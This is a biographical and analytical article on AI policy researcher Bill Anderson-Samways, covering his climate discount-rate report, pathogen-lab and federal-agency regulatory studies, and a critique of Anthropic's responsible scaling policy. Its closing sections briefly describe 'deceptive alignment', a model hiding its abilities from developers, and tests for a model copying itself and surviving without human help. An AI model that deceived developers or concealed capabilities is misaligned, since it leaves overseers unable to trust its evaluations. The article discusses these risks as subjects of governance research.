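# Bill Anderson-Samways: career and research in AI policy

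## From climate policy to AI governance: education, employers and present roles

Bill Anderson-Samways is a policy researcher who works on AI governance, the laws, institutions and company practices that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence. He studies frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and particularly the role of governments in regulating, securing and perhaps building it. He is a Senior Researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that the non-profit research organisation Rethink Priorities launched in 2023. According to his IAPS staff profile, he spends most of his time as a contract researcher at the RAND Corporation, a US non-profit research organisation. He is also seconded part-time to the AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their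 risks.

Anderson-Samways wrote about climate policy before he wrote about AI. His public research on AI includes two studies of regulation in other industries, a critique of the AI developer Anthropic's safety policy, and forecasts of whether the US government will build the first highly advanced AI.

### Cambridge and the Social Market Foundation

Anderson-Samways has a BA in Politics and International Relations and an MPhil in Anthropocene Studies, both from the University of Cambridge. The Anthropocene is a proposed name for the period in which human activity has become a main influence on the Earth's climate and ecosystems. Neither his IAPS profile nor his Social Market Foundation page gives the years of his degrees. His earliest documented employer is the Social Market Foundation, a think tank in Westminster, where he worked on climate policy.

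The climate section of the Social Market Foundation's *Latest Publications* lists one report by Anderson-Samways, *On Borrowed Time*, published on 14 June 2022. He wrote it with John Hobby, a researcher at the Intergenerational Foundation, which campaigns for younger and future generations. Anderson-Samways and Hobby (2022) examined how much the UK should pay now to avert the future costs of climate change, and whether it should raise the money through carbon pricing or borrowing. They started from the assumptions in the Treasury's Net Zero Review of October 2021, rather than their own ethical views, and assessed whether the rest of government policy was consistent with them. The review treats future people as the moral equals of present ones and is cautious about economic growth.

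They found that it was not, and the main culprit was the discount rate in the Green Book, the Treasury's manual for appraising public spending. A discount rate is the annual percentage by which an analyst marks down a future cost or benefit. The Green Book uses a formula that goes back to Frank Ramsey:

R = ρ + ηg

Here R is the discount rate, g is the expected growth of consumption, η (eta) measures aversion to inequality between generations, and ρ (rho) covers everything that makes the future count for less regardless of how rich people are then. The Green Book puts growth at 2% and η at 1. Its ρ combines 0.5% a year for "pure time preference", which gives people less weight simply because they live later, with 1% for the risk of catastrophe. R is therefore 3.5% for the first thirty years, then falls in steps to 1% for costs more than three centuries away.

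Anderson-Samways and Hobby wanted to remove the 0.5%. They argued that keeping it treats the pain of a person born earlier as worse than the same pain in a person born later, which few moral traditions accept. They took seriously the reply that people owe most to their nearest and dearest, but answered that climate change threatens those people's own children too. Removing the 0.5% would lower the rate from 3.5% to 3%. A £1,000 cost due in 2050 would then count as about £437 in 2022 instead of about £382, which could justify spending roughly a seventh more to prevent it.

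The discount rate's catastrophe term includes the probability of human extinction, because money spent on the climate would be wasted if everyone died for some other reason. The report cited the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about a 17% chance of extinction over the next hundred years from causes other than climate change, and converted this to 0.2% a year. That is well below the Green Book's 1%, although Anderson-Samways and Hobby attributed most of the gap to different definitions of the risk.

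They also wanted two corrections to the formula itself. The first, from the economist Johannes Emmerling and colleagues, deals with inequality within a generation:

R = ρ + ηg_pc + η²(g_med − g_pc)

The new terms are growth in income per head (g_pc) and growth in median income (g_med). With η at 1, the Green Book's value, the formula reduces to ρ plus the growth of the median income. If income per head grew by 2% a year and the median by 1%, the rate would drop from 3.5% to 2.5%. The second correction, from Christian Gollier, subtracts half of η² times the variance of growth, so that uncertainty about the future lowers the rate. With η at 1 and a standard deviation of two percentage points in growth, this lowers the rate by only 0.02 percentage points. The report predicted that the two corrections together would push the rate below the one Nicholas Stern used in his 2006 review of climate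 economics, but gave no figure. With the numbers above, nearly all of the reduction would come from the inequality term.

The report's description of the Green Book as neutral about inequality between generations is open to question. An analyst who was indifferent to how consumption is spread over time would set η at zero, which would remove growth from the formula and lower the rate to 1.5%. Anderson-Samways (2022) was more careful in *Net Zero*, a blog post of 20 July for the Intergenerational Foundation, where neutrality meant only that the formula should not magnify the effect of growth. The post also criticised the 2% growth forecast itself for depending on unproven technologies, such as burning plant matter for energy and storing the carbon.

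The discount rate affects the appraisal of particular measures, such as energy efficiency schemes, and so which generation pays on the way to 2050, but it does not determine the UK's climate targets or official carbon values. For the larger question of carbon pricing, Anderson-Samways and Hobby worked backwards from the net zero target. The government derives its carbon values from that target, and in 2022 the value was nearly £250 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Anderson-Samways and Hobby treated this as a ceiling for the price in the UK's emissions trading scheme and half of it, about £125, as a floor, since regulation would have to achieve the remaining cuts. On the same basis, the floor for 2030 was £140, while the Treasury was assuming about £50. The halving follows an Office for Budget Responsibility convention and is not an estimate of what pricing can achieve, and they offered the price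 path only as guidance. Higher prices would also reduce the need for borrowing. They thought borrowing was unfair to people who had not caused the problem, but still supported it for research and critical infrastructure. They wanted prices to rise gradually at first because of the energy crisis at the time.

At the report's online launch, the Social Market Foundation listed the Liberal Democrat MP Wera Hobhouse and Anderson-Samways, whom it described as one of its researchers. The blog post of 20 July already described him as a former researcher there, so he probably left within weeks of the report's publication.

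### Rethink Priorities and the turn to domestic regulation

His published profiles do not give a date for his move into AI. By June 2023 he was an Associate Researcher at Rethink Priorities, which began in 2018 and does research for funders and other organisations across a range of causes. He belonged to its 11-person AI Governance and Strategy team, which aimed to reduce catastrophic risks from the development and deployment of AI. Foundations and independent donors paid for the work, much of which the team did not publish.

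At the time, he was investigating how likely governments were to become involved in developing advanced AI and what forms their involvement could take. He pursued that question in 2023 using data on past inventions and in 2025 using forecasts.

The team had meanwhile narrowed its work to four areas, most of which had started only in the second quarter of 2023. One group studied the governance of computing power, mostly US controls on AI chip exports. Another worked on China, and a third on safety measures that AI companies could adopt. Anderson-Samways joined the fourth, on US regulation, with Ashwin Acharya and Patrick Levermore. This group planned to spend its first three months mainly advising contacts in think tanks, technical organisations and government who already had the standing to influence US policy. It intended to build its own expertise and deal directly with regulators later.

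The team said it changed direction partly because major domestic AI policy that would reduce large-scale risks now looked more likely or more achievable than people had believed in 2022. Governments and the public had also become more interested in and concerned about AI than anyone had expected for 2023, so the team saw reason to pay somewhat more attention to governments and less to companies. It had previously thought about governments largely in terms of national security, and now wanted to give more weight to ordinary legislation and regulation.

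The team preferred quick work because events were moving fast. Decision-makers were asking for more help than the staff could provide, and a long strategic study might be out of date by the time it appeared. The team planned to shorten its projects, split large ones into several smaller outputs, and have each person do one major thing at a time. It also planned to argue for particular proposals more often, while still putting most of its effort into working out which proposals were best. It described most of these changes as small or moderate, and said it might reverse them if there were fewer opportunities to influence policy.

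Anderson-Samways worked both on the study of government involvement, the kind of strategic research the team was now doing less of, and on US regulation, where it was expanding. The team's reasons for the change explain how his work came to include regulation, but not why he left climate policy.

### The launch of IAPS

In the second half of 2023, the team's work took a new name, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Rethink Priorities' *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* announced that Rethink Priorities had launched IAPS to reduce risks from frontier AI. IAPS's own fuller statement, which has the same title, is undated, but it mentions work planned for 2024, and the old team was still using its own name in June 2023.

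IAPS started with three teams. The AI regulation team worked on American standards, rules and legislation. Among other questions, it studied how to set up and run an agency for advanced AI, and how regulators could update their rules quickly while still basing them on evidence. It drew partly on the regulation of other sectors, as Anderson-Samways did in his studies of pathogen laboratories and federal agencies. The compute governance team continued to work on export controls and proposals for governing AI hardware. An international team combined work on China with research on how countries might govern frontier AI together. Safety practices inside AI companies, one of the four areas in June, no longer had their own team.

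IAPS spun out of Rethink Priorities with its own name, mission and research teams, but it remained legally and financially tied to its parent, which acts as its fiscal sponsor. In a fiscal sponsorship, an established charity lends a project its legal and tax-exempt status so that the project can receive donations without becoming a charity itself. According to IAPS's *Governance*, in April 2026, about two and a half years after the launch, the institute was still accountable to Rethink Priorities' board of directors, and Rethink Priorities' operations department met its operational needs.

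IAPS has since promoted Jenny Marron to Executive Director, according to its announcement, *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Appoints Jenny Marron as Executive Director*. Marron had joined in October 2024 after working at the White House National Security Council and the State Department. Co-founder Peter Wildeford became Chief Strategy Officer. The announcement does not mention a separation from Rethink Priorities.

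IAPS refuses money from for-profit organisations and any other funding that it thinks could compromise its independence. This policy matters most for Anderson-Samways's critique of Anthropic, because the institute could not have taken money from that company or its commercial rivals under its own rules.

### Job titles, RAND and the AI Security Institute

In December 2024 the Social Market Foundation still described Anderson-Samways as a Research Analyst on IAPS's Policy & Standards team, a name not used for any of the three original teams. The foundation, a former employer, may not have kept the page up to date, so he may have changed jobs before then. By 20 June 2025 his IAPS profile listed him as a Senior Researcher on the Frontier Security team, working on partnerships between government and industry in the development, deployment and security of advanced AI.

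The information about RAND and AISI comes from the same profile. If he spends most of his time at RAND, IAPS and AISI together receive less than half of it, even though IAPS lists him as staff. The profile gives no start date for either arrangement and does not describe his work in each. It may also be out of date, since its wording on 14 November 2026 was the same as in June 2025. It is therefore better evidence that he held these roles in mid-2025 than that he still held them in late 2026.

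AISI grew out of the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce. The government launched it as the AI Safety Institute at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. Peter Kyle, then science secretary, announced its present name, the AI Security Institute, in February 2025. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that "security" better reflected the institute's focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud.

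The IAPS profile places the AI Security Institute (AISI) in the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the British government. This is correct now but was wrong in June 2025, when the profile already said it. In July 2025 AISI described itself as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. On 22 July 2026 the government announced, in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), that it was distributing that department's functions among others and moving responsibility for AISI to the Cabinet Office. By November 2026 AISI listed itself under the Cabinet Office on the government's website. Because the reorganisation made the profile correct, its accuracy is not evidence that anyone has updated it.

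One web search each for RAND and AISI publications in Anderson-Samways's name found none. This is weak evidence about how much he has done at either place, because a single search can miss co-authored papers and people on contract or secondment may write mainly for internal readers.

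## Lessons for AI regulation from pathogen laboratories and federal agencies

As a research analyst at IAPS, Anderson-Samways co-wrote two papers on lessons for AI regulators from other industries. The first, *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023), is a case study of a US programme that controls dangerous pathogens. They chose the programme because pathogen research, like AI development, has risks that are hard to forecast, involves technology that changes quickly, and can cause harm during research as well as after a product's release. Ashwin Acharya had worked with Anderson-Samways on US regulation at Rethink Priorities, but had left IAPS by the time the paper came out on 15 December 2023.

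### How the Federal Select Agent Program works

The Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP) registers and inspects US laboratories that hold any of more than 80 listed pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) oversees the agents that threaten people, and a branch of the Department of Agriculture oversees those that threaten crops and livestock. With some exemptions, nobody may possess, use or transfer a select agent without registering. Registration covers only the agents named in it, so a laboratory that wants to work with another agent must apply again.

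An applicant appoints a "responsible official" to oversee compliance, and the FBI runs background checks on the organisation, the official and everyone who will work with the agents. Government agencies and accredited public academic institutions are exempt from the organisational check. The laboratory also needs a security plan against theft and loss, a safety plan against infection and accidental release, and a plan for responding to incidents. Inspectors then visit, interview staff and work through checklists based on a standard biosafety handbook.

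Inspectors return every three years before renewing a laboratory's registration, and at least once in between, often without notice. They also inspect after a release or when a laboratory wants to make a significant change to its registration. If they find serious violations, the government can suspend or revoke the registration, and the laboratory must stop using the agent immediately.

The most dangerous select agents form a top tier with extra rules. Laboratories holding them must assess each person's suitability for access, install intrusion detection and hold yearly briefings on insider threats, according to *Trimming tiers* (2025), a paper on how agents might be moved to a lower tier or removed from the list. A few kinds of experiment need separate permission whatever the agent's tier, such as making a select agent resistant to a drug that doctors use against it.

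### How well it works

Anderson-Samways and Acharya relied on published documents and on interviews with three former CDC officials, all trained microbiologists who had worked as inspectors. One had since become a senior official at a laboratory that FSAP inspects. All three thought registration was effective. Two checked the paper for accuracy.

The main figure in the programme's favour is that it suspended or revoked 10 registrations from 2003 through 2016. Anderson-Samways and Acharya considered this a reasonably high proportion of the roughly 300 registered organisations. However, 300 is the count for a single year, while the 10 cases are spread over fourteen years, an average of less than one a year. The figure shows that regulators acted on serious violations, but it does not measure how many accidents they prevented. It also excludes laboratories that never passed the first inspection,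 which the interviewees said existed but did not say how many there were.

The record on restricted experiments is more direct evidence, because each refusal concerned a specific experiment that somebody wanted to do. From January 2014 to December 2021 the CDC received 113 requests for experiments that might need special permission. Twenty did need it, and the CDC refused eight of those because they could have made a human disease harder to control. The paper's summary rounds this to about 10 experiments prevented. But the restricted requests came from only nine organisations, 3% of those registered, so this part of the programme affects very few laboratories.

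The suspension figures come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO's own assessment was less favourable. Its *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) reported that safety lapses were continuing and that some agencies were overseeing their own laboratories, a possible conflict of interest. It recommended 11 changes. It also reported that some experts and laboratory staff were concerned that inspections might miss the riskiest work, partly because the programme had never formally assessed which activities were riskiest.

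The rules may also slow useful research. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, over 20% of researchers working with select agents said the rules affected their collaborations, and about 40% said they had spent research money on security upgrades. One interviewee's colleague faced a year's wait for registration. A 2015 literature review found contradictory evidence on whether FSAP had held back research. Anderson-Samways and Acharya left the question open.

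### Licences for research and government inspectors

Most licensing systems apply when a company wants to sell or use a product. FSAP applies from the start of research, because a select agent can infect a researcher or be stolen while it is still in the laboratory. Anderson-Samways and Acharya thought this was a good precedent for AI, because someone could steal or leak a dangerous model before its release. They also mentioned the more speculative possibility that a system with the wrong goals could cause harm during training. They wanted licences only for the highest-risk models, so that the rules would not stifle smaller projects or entrench the largest companies.

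The comparison is weaker for deciding who needs a licence, because a laboratory knows when it is ordering anthrax, but an AI developer may not know what a model can do until after training. The paper proposed looking for warning signs, such as an unusually large model, a new kind of training data or behaviour that had preceded dangerous abilities in earlier systems. Regulators could record these signs in a database and demand more caution from developers whose models showed them.

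FSAP's history also suggests that strict rules may come late. The government introduced controls on transfers after a scare involving Larry Wayne Harris, and extended them to possession after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed. Anderson-Samways and Acharya thought that AI rules of similar strength might have to wait for a "warning shot".

They found no sign that FSAP delegated inspections to outside firms. Most laboratory staff whom GAO interviewed thought the government's inspectors had the right expertise, and many inspectors had doctorates in microbiology or related fields. The former officials were more critical. One said some inspectors came straight from university and started work after five days of training. Another said people lost touch with practical research once they joined the CDC.

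Anderson-Samways and Acharya concluded that outside experts should advise inspectors and check their findings, but that the case for replacing the inspectors was unclear. As an example of how an outside check might help, they cited Dugway, a US Army facility that had shipped anthrax even though its own tests showed that too much was still present. They guessed that Dugway would have found an independent result harder to ignore. They were less confident that the government could hire comparable inspectors for AI, where private salaries are much higher.

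### Why a list of known pathogens is not enough

FSAP applies standard checklists to a fixed list of agents. The alternative is risk-based regulation, in which the regulator assesses the danger of each activity. Anderson-Samways and Acharya saw advantages in checklists, which are clear, suit hazards with well-understood controls, and help even experts remember every step of a complicated task.

Their main criticism was that the list covers only what is already known to be dangerous. If a researcher alters an unlisted virus so that it spreads more easily between people, FSAP has no authority over the work, even if the result is more dangerous than anything on the list. Many specialists think engineered pathogens pose the largest biological tail risks, which are unlikely but would cause very large harm. Other US policies covered some of this research in 2023, but only at institutions with federal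 funding.

A longer list would not solve the problem, because experts can disagree about whether an experiment would produce a dangerous pathogen. In 2010 a committee of the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, considered whether regulators could replace the list with predictions from genetic sequences. It concluded that such predictions would not be certain enough for many decades, since the harm a pathogen does depends on its host and environment as well as its genes. It also warned that anyone who could predict a dangerous sequence could probably design one. The committee suggested a database that would put a "yellow flag" on sequences of concern.

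The committee was more sympathetic to the list than Anderson-Samways and Acharya were. It described the programme's purpose as keeping known agents away from people who might use them as weapons, and tracking stocks as they pass between laboratories. A list serves that purpose well, so the failure to cover engineered pathogens is more a gap in US law as a whole than a fault in how FSAP does its job. However, a country that modelled its AI regulation on FSAP would reproduce the gap.

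Later reports describe much the same gap. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) found no overarching federal law on laboratory safety with enforceable penalties beyond FSAP, which covers only certain agents. *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (2025), from Texas A&M's Bush School, called federal policy fragmented, with major gaps in some areas and overly burdensome rules in others. RAND's *Identifying and Closing Gaps in the Federal Select Agent Program* (Williams, Popescu and Berke, 2025) surveyed the programme's gaps and suggested ways to mitigate them in view of new biotechnologies. These reports support the diagnosis in *Catching Bugs* but are not evidence about AI.

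Canada combines a list with risk-based rules. Any laboratory that carries out controlled activities with human pathogens or toxins needs a licence. To get one, a research laboratory must submit a plan for controlling its risks, including those from research that could be misused, such as work that makes a pathogen more dangerous. Canada also has stricter rules for a list of especially sensitive agents, but these agents account for only 0.2% of the laboratory work it regulates. Anderson-Samways and Acharya preferred the Canadian system to the British one because it covers more. Britain requires a risk assessment before anyone genetically modifies a pathogen, but seems to miss other ways of enhancing one. They gave no accident figures, and the one interviewee who favoured the Canadian system had only a weak impression of it and had never worked there.

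Several official reviews had proposed making FSAP more risk-based, but little changed. One interviewee thought that CDC leaders worried about a lack of expertise and about legal liability. If an accident happens under a checklist, the CDC can reply that the laboratory should have followed it, but if an inspector misjudges a risk, the CDC may be to blame.

For AI, Anderson-Samways and Acharya recommended using both methods, with checklists for known dangers and case-by-case assessment for the rest. They worried that companies would train models to pass published tests, so they wanted regulators to keep such tests private and change them often. They drew some evidence of this problem from FSAP, where a review of about 2,250 violations found that unannounced inspections uncovered more of the high-risk ones than scheduled inspections did. However, a company cannot follow a checklist it has not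 seen, so secrecy removes the advantage of clarity. They partly avoided this by limiting secrecy to tests that outside auditors would run.

They also thought that the abilities of future AI models might be too unpredictable for formal risk assessment. In that case, they suggested slowing or pausing development until prediction improved, investing more in safety research, or using several independent safeguards so that no single failure would be disastrous. The argument that unpredictability could justify a pause was their own, whereas the 2010 committee had proposed a database in response to a similar problem.

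In an editorial note, Anderson-Samways and Acharya admitted that some of their lessons for AI did not rest on evidence from FSAP. Some were proposals, such as licensing, that AI experts already had good reason to support and for which FSAP was an interesting model. Others were general points about regulation that they came across during their research, such as some benefits of checklists. The paper is therefore more useful for showing how a licensing system could work than for establishing that AI needs one.

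### A systematic search for better precedents

Think tanks had written several case studies for AI regulation, including *Catching Bugs*, mostly choosing their subjects by intuition. The second paper, *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024), published on 3 April, was an attempt to choose more carefully by searching US federal agencies for the ones most worth studying. Acharya was again a co-author, along with research assistant Oscar Delaney and IAPS's acting co-director, Zoe Williams, who had commented on the first paper.

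They drew six variables from the earlier case studies, including *Catching Bugs*, and looked for agencies with extreme scores, which they defined as the top 5%:

- **Intensiveness:** the number of words such as "shall" and "must" in an agency's part of the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of US federal rules.
- **Expertise:** the share of its staff with a doctorate.
- **Enforcement:** its fines on companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms. They took each agency's 1,000 largest fines since 2000 and combined the total value, the number above $30 million and the number above 0.1% of the company's market value.
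- **Risk assessment:** how often its regulations contain any of 23 main terms, such as "risk assessment" and "safety analysis", or variations on them.
- **Uncertainty:** the same kind of count for 24 terms, such as "sensitivity analysis" and "Monte Carlo", a method that uses repeated random simulation.
- **Tail risk:** a count for 20 terms, such as "catastrophic risk" and "black swan".

Anderson-Samways and colleagues checked the last three lists by asking specialists in regulation whether each term captured the idea, then calculated how far the specialists agreed beyond chance. On the scale they preferred, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The risk-assessment terms scored 0.86 and the uncertainty terms 0.38, but the tail-risk terms scored −0.02, so they discarded that measure. The word counts were also unconvincing, because 136 of the 160 matches came from the Federal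 Crop Insurance Corporation, where "catastrophic risk protection" is a type of crop insurance.

This was a serious loss, since *Catching Bugs* had found FSAP weakest on tail risk. The search could not identify agencies that handle it better. Interviews did not settle the matter either. Two of the five experts the team consulted thought no US agency explicitly tried to deal with tail risks, while others named agencies that they thought did.

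### How the scoring works

The remaining five measures use different units, so the team rescaled each one to run from 0 to 1:

x′ = (x − min) / (max − min)

Here x is an agency's value, and min and max are the lowest and highest values for any agency. An agency's overall score comes from the mean of its rescaled values. The normalised scale shows how far apart agencies are, while a percentile gives only their order. In the summary table, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, both round to the 100th percentile. On the normalised scale, the EPA scores 1 and the Federal Reserve 0.54, both far above the average agency's 0.03.

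The published totals are enough to reconstruct these two scores, assuming that the lowest value on each measure is zero:

| Measure | EPA | Federal Reserve | EPA, rescaled | Federal Reserve, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictive words | 4,823,377 | 400,042 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Staff with doctorates | 12.8% | 19.2% | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Fines (combined score out of 100) | 66.7 | 13.0 | 0.78 | 0.15 |
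| Risk-assessment terms | 409 | 1,165 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Uncertainty terms | 94 | 11 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Mean | | | 0.69 | 0.37 |

If the EPA's mean, the highest, is set to 1, the other is 0.54. More than half of the Federal Reserve's score comes from a single measure, the count of risk-assessment terms, and nearly half of those terms are in one regulation on how much capital banks must hold. The search terms included "risk-weighted", a standard term in such rules. A risk weight is often a fixed percentage for a whole class of loans or investments, which is closer to a checklist than to the case-by-case judgement that *Catching Bugs* recommended. Two other bank regulators have capital rules with almost the same number of matches, so the search may have counted largely the same text three times. This helps explain why six of the eight highest-scoring regulators in the summary table are financial.

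The doctorate measure is a proportion, but the others are totals or depend mostly on totals, which also gives an advantage to agencies with a long rulebook or many large companies to fine.

### How far to trust the results

Three of the five interviewees objected that the words in a regulation may not reflect what an agency does in practice. Anderson-Samways and colleagues agreed that this was the most important limitation of their word counts. They said the Federal Register, the government's daily record of rules and notices, would give a better picture of practice but was much longer and harder to sample reliably. They left that work to future research.

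They also replied that the interviews gave some support to the measures. The interviewees were academics and former officials with decades of experience across many agencies, and the team asked them to name the strongest agencies on each variable. Interviewees named the EPA on all six variables. On risk assessment, most of the agencies they named were in or near the top tenth of the data.

The interviews agreed much less with the data on enforcement. Three interviewees named the Department of Transportation as a strong enforcer, but its fines put it only in the 36th percentile. One named the Department of Agriculture, which was in the 4th percentile. Fines don't capture other kinds of enforcement. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, generally makes companies stop selling dangerous products instead of fining them. The team said no broader data existed. The Food and Drug Administration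 also had no matches for uncertainty, although two interviewees thought it handled uncertainty particularly well.

The Department of Agriculture branch that helps to run FSAP, the pathogen programme, was in the top 5% for risk-assessment terms, although *Catching Bugs* had criticised FSAP for relying on checklists. Both findings can be true because the branch has many other duties, so an agency's total is a poor guide to any one of its programmes.

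Anderson-Samways and colleagues defended the search as a way to produce a long list of candidates, and said that it could not prove one agency better than another. That defence is reasonable, because a researcher who picks a poor candidate will soon find out. The team itself called rules on hemp farming and train horns "amusingly irrelevant", though they were among the highest-scoring regulations. The team also did not treat a high score as an endorsement. They warned that too many restrictions could burden small businesses, and that pursuing intensive regulation for its own sake would probably be damaging.

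They used their own judgement to narrow the list. Besides the EPA and the financial regulators, they singled out the office that licenses commercial rocket launches, the Department of Energy's safety rules for nuclear facilities, and the Department of Defense's rules on radiation doses and classified information. As far as they knew, nobody had studied these three as models for regulating advanced AI.

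## Testing Anthropic's scaling policy against UK government guidance

Between his two studies of other industries, Anderson-Samways worked on *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024), a critique of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy (RSP). An RSP is a developer's published commitment to apply stricter safeguards as its models reach higher levels of risk. The report, published on 11 March 2024, compared Anthropic's policy with guidance from the UK government. His co-authors, all at IAPS, were Shaun Ee (policy and strategy manager), Joe O'Brien and Marie Buhl (research analysts), and Zoe Williams.

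### The guidance and the first RSP

The guidance was the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), published on 27 October, a few days before the Bletchley Park summit. It covered nine areas, and the first was "responsible capability scaling". Here the government listed seven kinds of practice:

- assessing risks before developing or deploying a model, and monitoring them afterwards
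- setting risk thresholds in advance
- committing to particular safeguards at each threshold
- adapting safeguards to each stage of development and deployment
- preparing to pause if the safeguards were not ready
- sharing details of risks and safeguards with governments and other companies
- setting up internal accountability and outside verification

Under the UK government's guidance, thresholds would be specific enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. Companies would tell the authorities when a model crossed a threshold, and again before deploying it. But the government called the document a potential menu, not policy, and said it was not suggesting any particular combination of measures, so a company could ignore parts of it without breaking a rule.

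Anthropic (2023) had published its first RSP on 19 September. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US biosafety levels for laboratories. ASL-1 models, such as a chess program, posed no risk of catastrophe. ASL-2 covered the leading models of the day, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it passed half of a set of tests for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4, but guessed that one sign would be AI becoming the primary source of national security risk in a field such as biological weapons.

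Each level had containment measures, mostly against theft of the model, and deployment measures against misuse by customers or staff. Anthropic promised to test models every three months and whenever "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better training methods) grew fourfold. It aimed for a sixfold safety margin so that the tests would trigger early. If a model came close to the next level before the containment measures were ready, it would pause training.

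### What the Cambridge score of 82% measured

Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and 13 colleagues had already compared six companies' policies with the guidance in October 2023, writing for Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. They gave each company 0, 1 or 2 points on each of 42 practices. Anthropic came first with 82% of the available points, Google DeepMind and Microsoft each got 75%, and Meta came last with 48%.

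The score covered all nine areas and all the safety policies Anthropic had submitted, so it did not measure the RSP alone. Anthropic lost most of its points on controls over training data, which have little to do with scaling. It did well on scaling partly because no other company had published a scaling policy. The two points it received for having risk thresholds are also weak evidence that anyone could apply them.

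Anderson-Samways and colleagues looked at that narrower question. From 27 detailed practices on scaling, each researcher picked six that they thought an RSP needed to reduce catastrophic risk significantly. They kept the eight that at least half of them had chosen, merged two of those, and gave no scores. They praised Anthropic for combining forecasts with tests of current abilities, for planning for a pause, and for requiring safeguards to achieve a result, not just follow a procedure. They agreed with the Cambridge group on two of the main weaknesses, which were that Anthropic shared too little with governments and too little with outside auditors.

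### Four criticisms

The first criticism was that experts could easily disagree about whether a model had caused a "significant increase" in risk or become the "primary source" of it. The ASL-4 wording was also relative, since AI would have to match the risk from everything else. If the risk of a biological attack without AI rose to 10% a year, the risk from AI would have to reach 10% before ASL-4 applied. If better defences reduced the other risks, a model could reach ASL-4 without becoming more dangerous. A less scrupulous company could also choose whichever estimate of the baseline suited it. Anderson-Samways and colleagues wanted thresholds based on the absolute risk that AI added.

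They also wanted finer categories, because a significant increase in cyber risk might be very different from a significant increase in biological risk and need different safeguards. Anthropic already tested for some dangers separately but had not tied each test to a level of harm to society.

The only clause they found on informing governments was about loosening the RSP in an extreme emergency, after consulting the authorities. They missed one other passage, in which Anthropic promised to work with law enforcement or national security bodies in the most serious cases of attempted misuse at ASL-3. The criticism still stands, because that passage concerns dangerous users and did not oblige Anthropic to tell anyone that a model had become dangerous.

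Finally, Anthropic planned external audits only at ASL-4. Anderson-Samways and colleagues wanted outsiders to check the test methods and every result from ASL-3 onwards. They pointed to aviation, where manufacturers inspect suppliers and governments inspect manufacturers. Their example, a panel that blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane, also shows that several layers of inspection can fail.

### What the proposed thresholds would mean

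Anderson-Samways and colleagues took their numbers from a 2016 survey by Flamberg and colleagues of the limits that regulators set in other industries on "societal risk", the risk of a single event that kills many people. For events killing at least 1,000 people, the most lenient maximum was 1 in 10,000 a year, which the UK's Health and Safety Executive set in 1991 and later tightened tenfold. The strictest was the Czech limit for hazardous facilities, 1 in 10 billion a year, which may be unrealistic for many such facilities. Regulators often set a second, "broadly acceptable" level about 100 times lower than the maximum.

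The report tentatively proposed the maximum as the threshold for ASL-4 and the broadly acceptable level as the threshold for ASL-3:

| Yearly chance of an event killing 1,000 or more | Most lenient limit | Strictest limit |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-4 begins | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| ASL-3 begins | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 trillion |

These figures apply to a model's risk before safeguards. The two columns differ by a factor of a million, so choosing between them matters far more than the gap between ASL-3 and ASL-4. The limits would also fall as the number of deaths rose. If they fell in exact proportion, the lenient ASL-4 limit for events killing at least N people would be:

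F(N) = (1 / 10,000) × (1,000 / N)

For a million deaths, that is 1 in 10 million a year.

The figure of 1,000 deaths simplifies Anthropic's definition of a catastrophe, which was "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage". A cyber-attack that did that much damage but killed few people would count under the RSP but not under these limits.

The report's best argument that Anthropic's thresholds were too high used Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's 2017 estimate that, without AI, the chance of a bioweapons disaster killing more than 1,000 people was above 1% a year. If AI had to match that risk before ASL-4 applied, Anthropic would be tolerating at least 100 times the proposal's most lenient limit.

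The alternative is demanding under the same estimate. If the baseline is exactly 1%, a model would reach ASL-4 on the lenient limit by raising the yearly risk to 1.01%, and ASL-3 by raising it to 1.0001%, an increase of one part in 10,000. Almost any model that gave an attacker some real help might qualify.

### Can anyone estimate such small risks?

The report acknowledged that very low probabilities "can be hard to measure" and that even a subjective estimate might not be possible for some risks. It suggested using qualitative thresholds alongside numerical ones, and said that a government or industry body should set the eventual standard. It did not explain how a company would show that the risk from its model was below 1 in a million.

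Anthropic had suggested experiments that compare people working on a dangerous task with and without a model, but these would have to be impractically large. If half the unaided group succeeded, and risk rose in proportion to success, detecting an improvement of one part in 10,000 would take more than a billion people in each group by the usual statistical standards. A company would instead have to multiply several judgements, such as how many people want to attack, how many would use the model and how much it would help them.

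Tests may also miss some of a model's abilities. Anderson-Samways and colleagues cited research in which offering a language model a $300,000 tip improved its answers, which suggests that ordinary tests may not show the best a model can do. They also worried about "deceptive alignment", in which a model appears to share its developers' aims but does not, and might hide what it can do. They suggested that developers estimate the probability of such deception and include it in their assessment, which would let them report the risk more honestly, though with more uncertainty.

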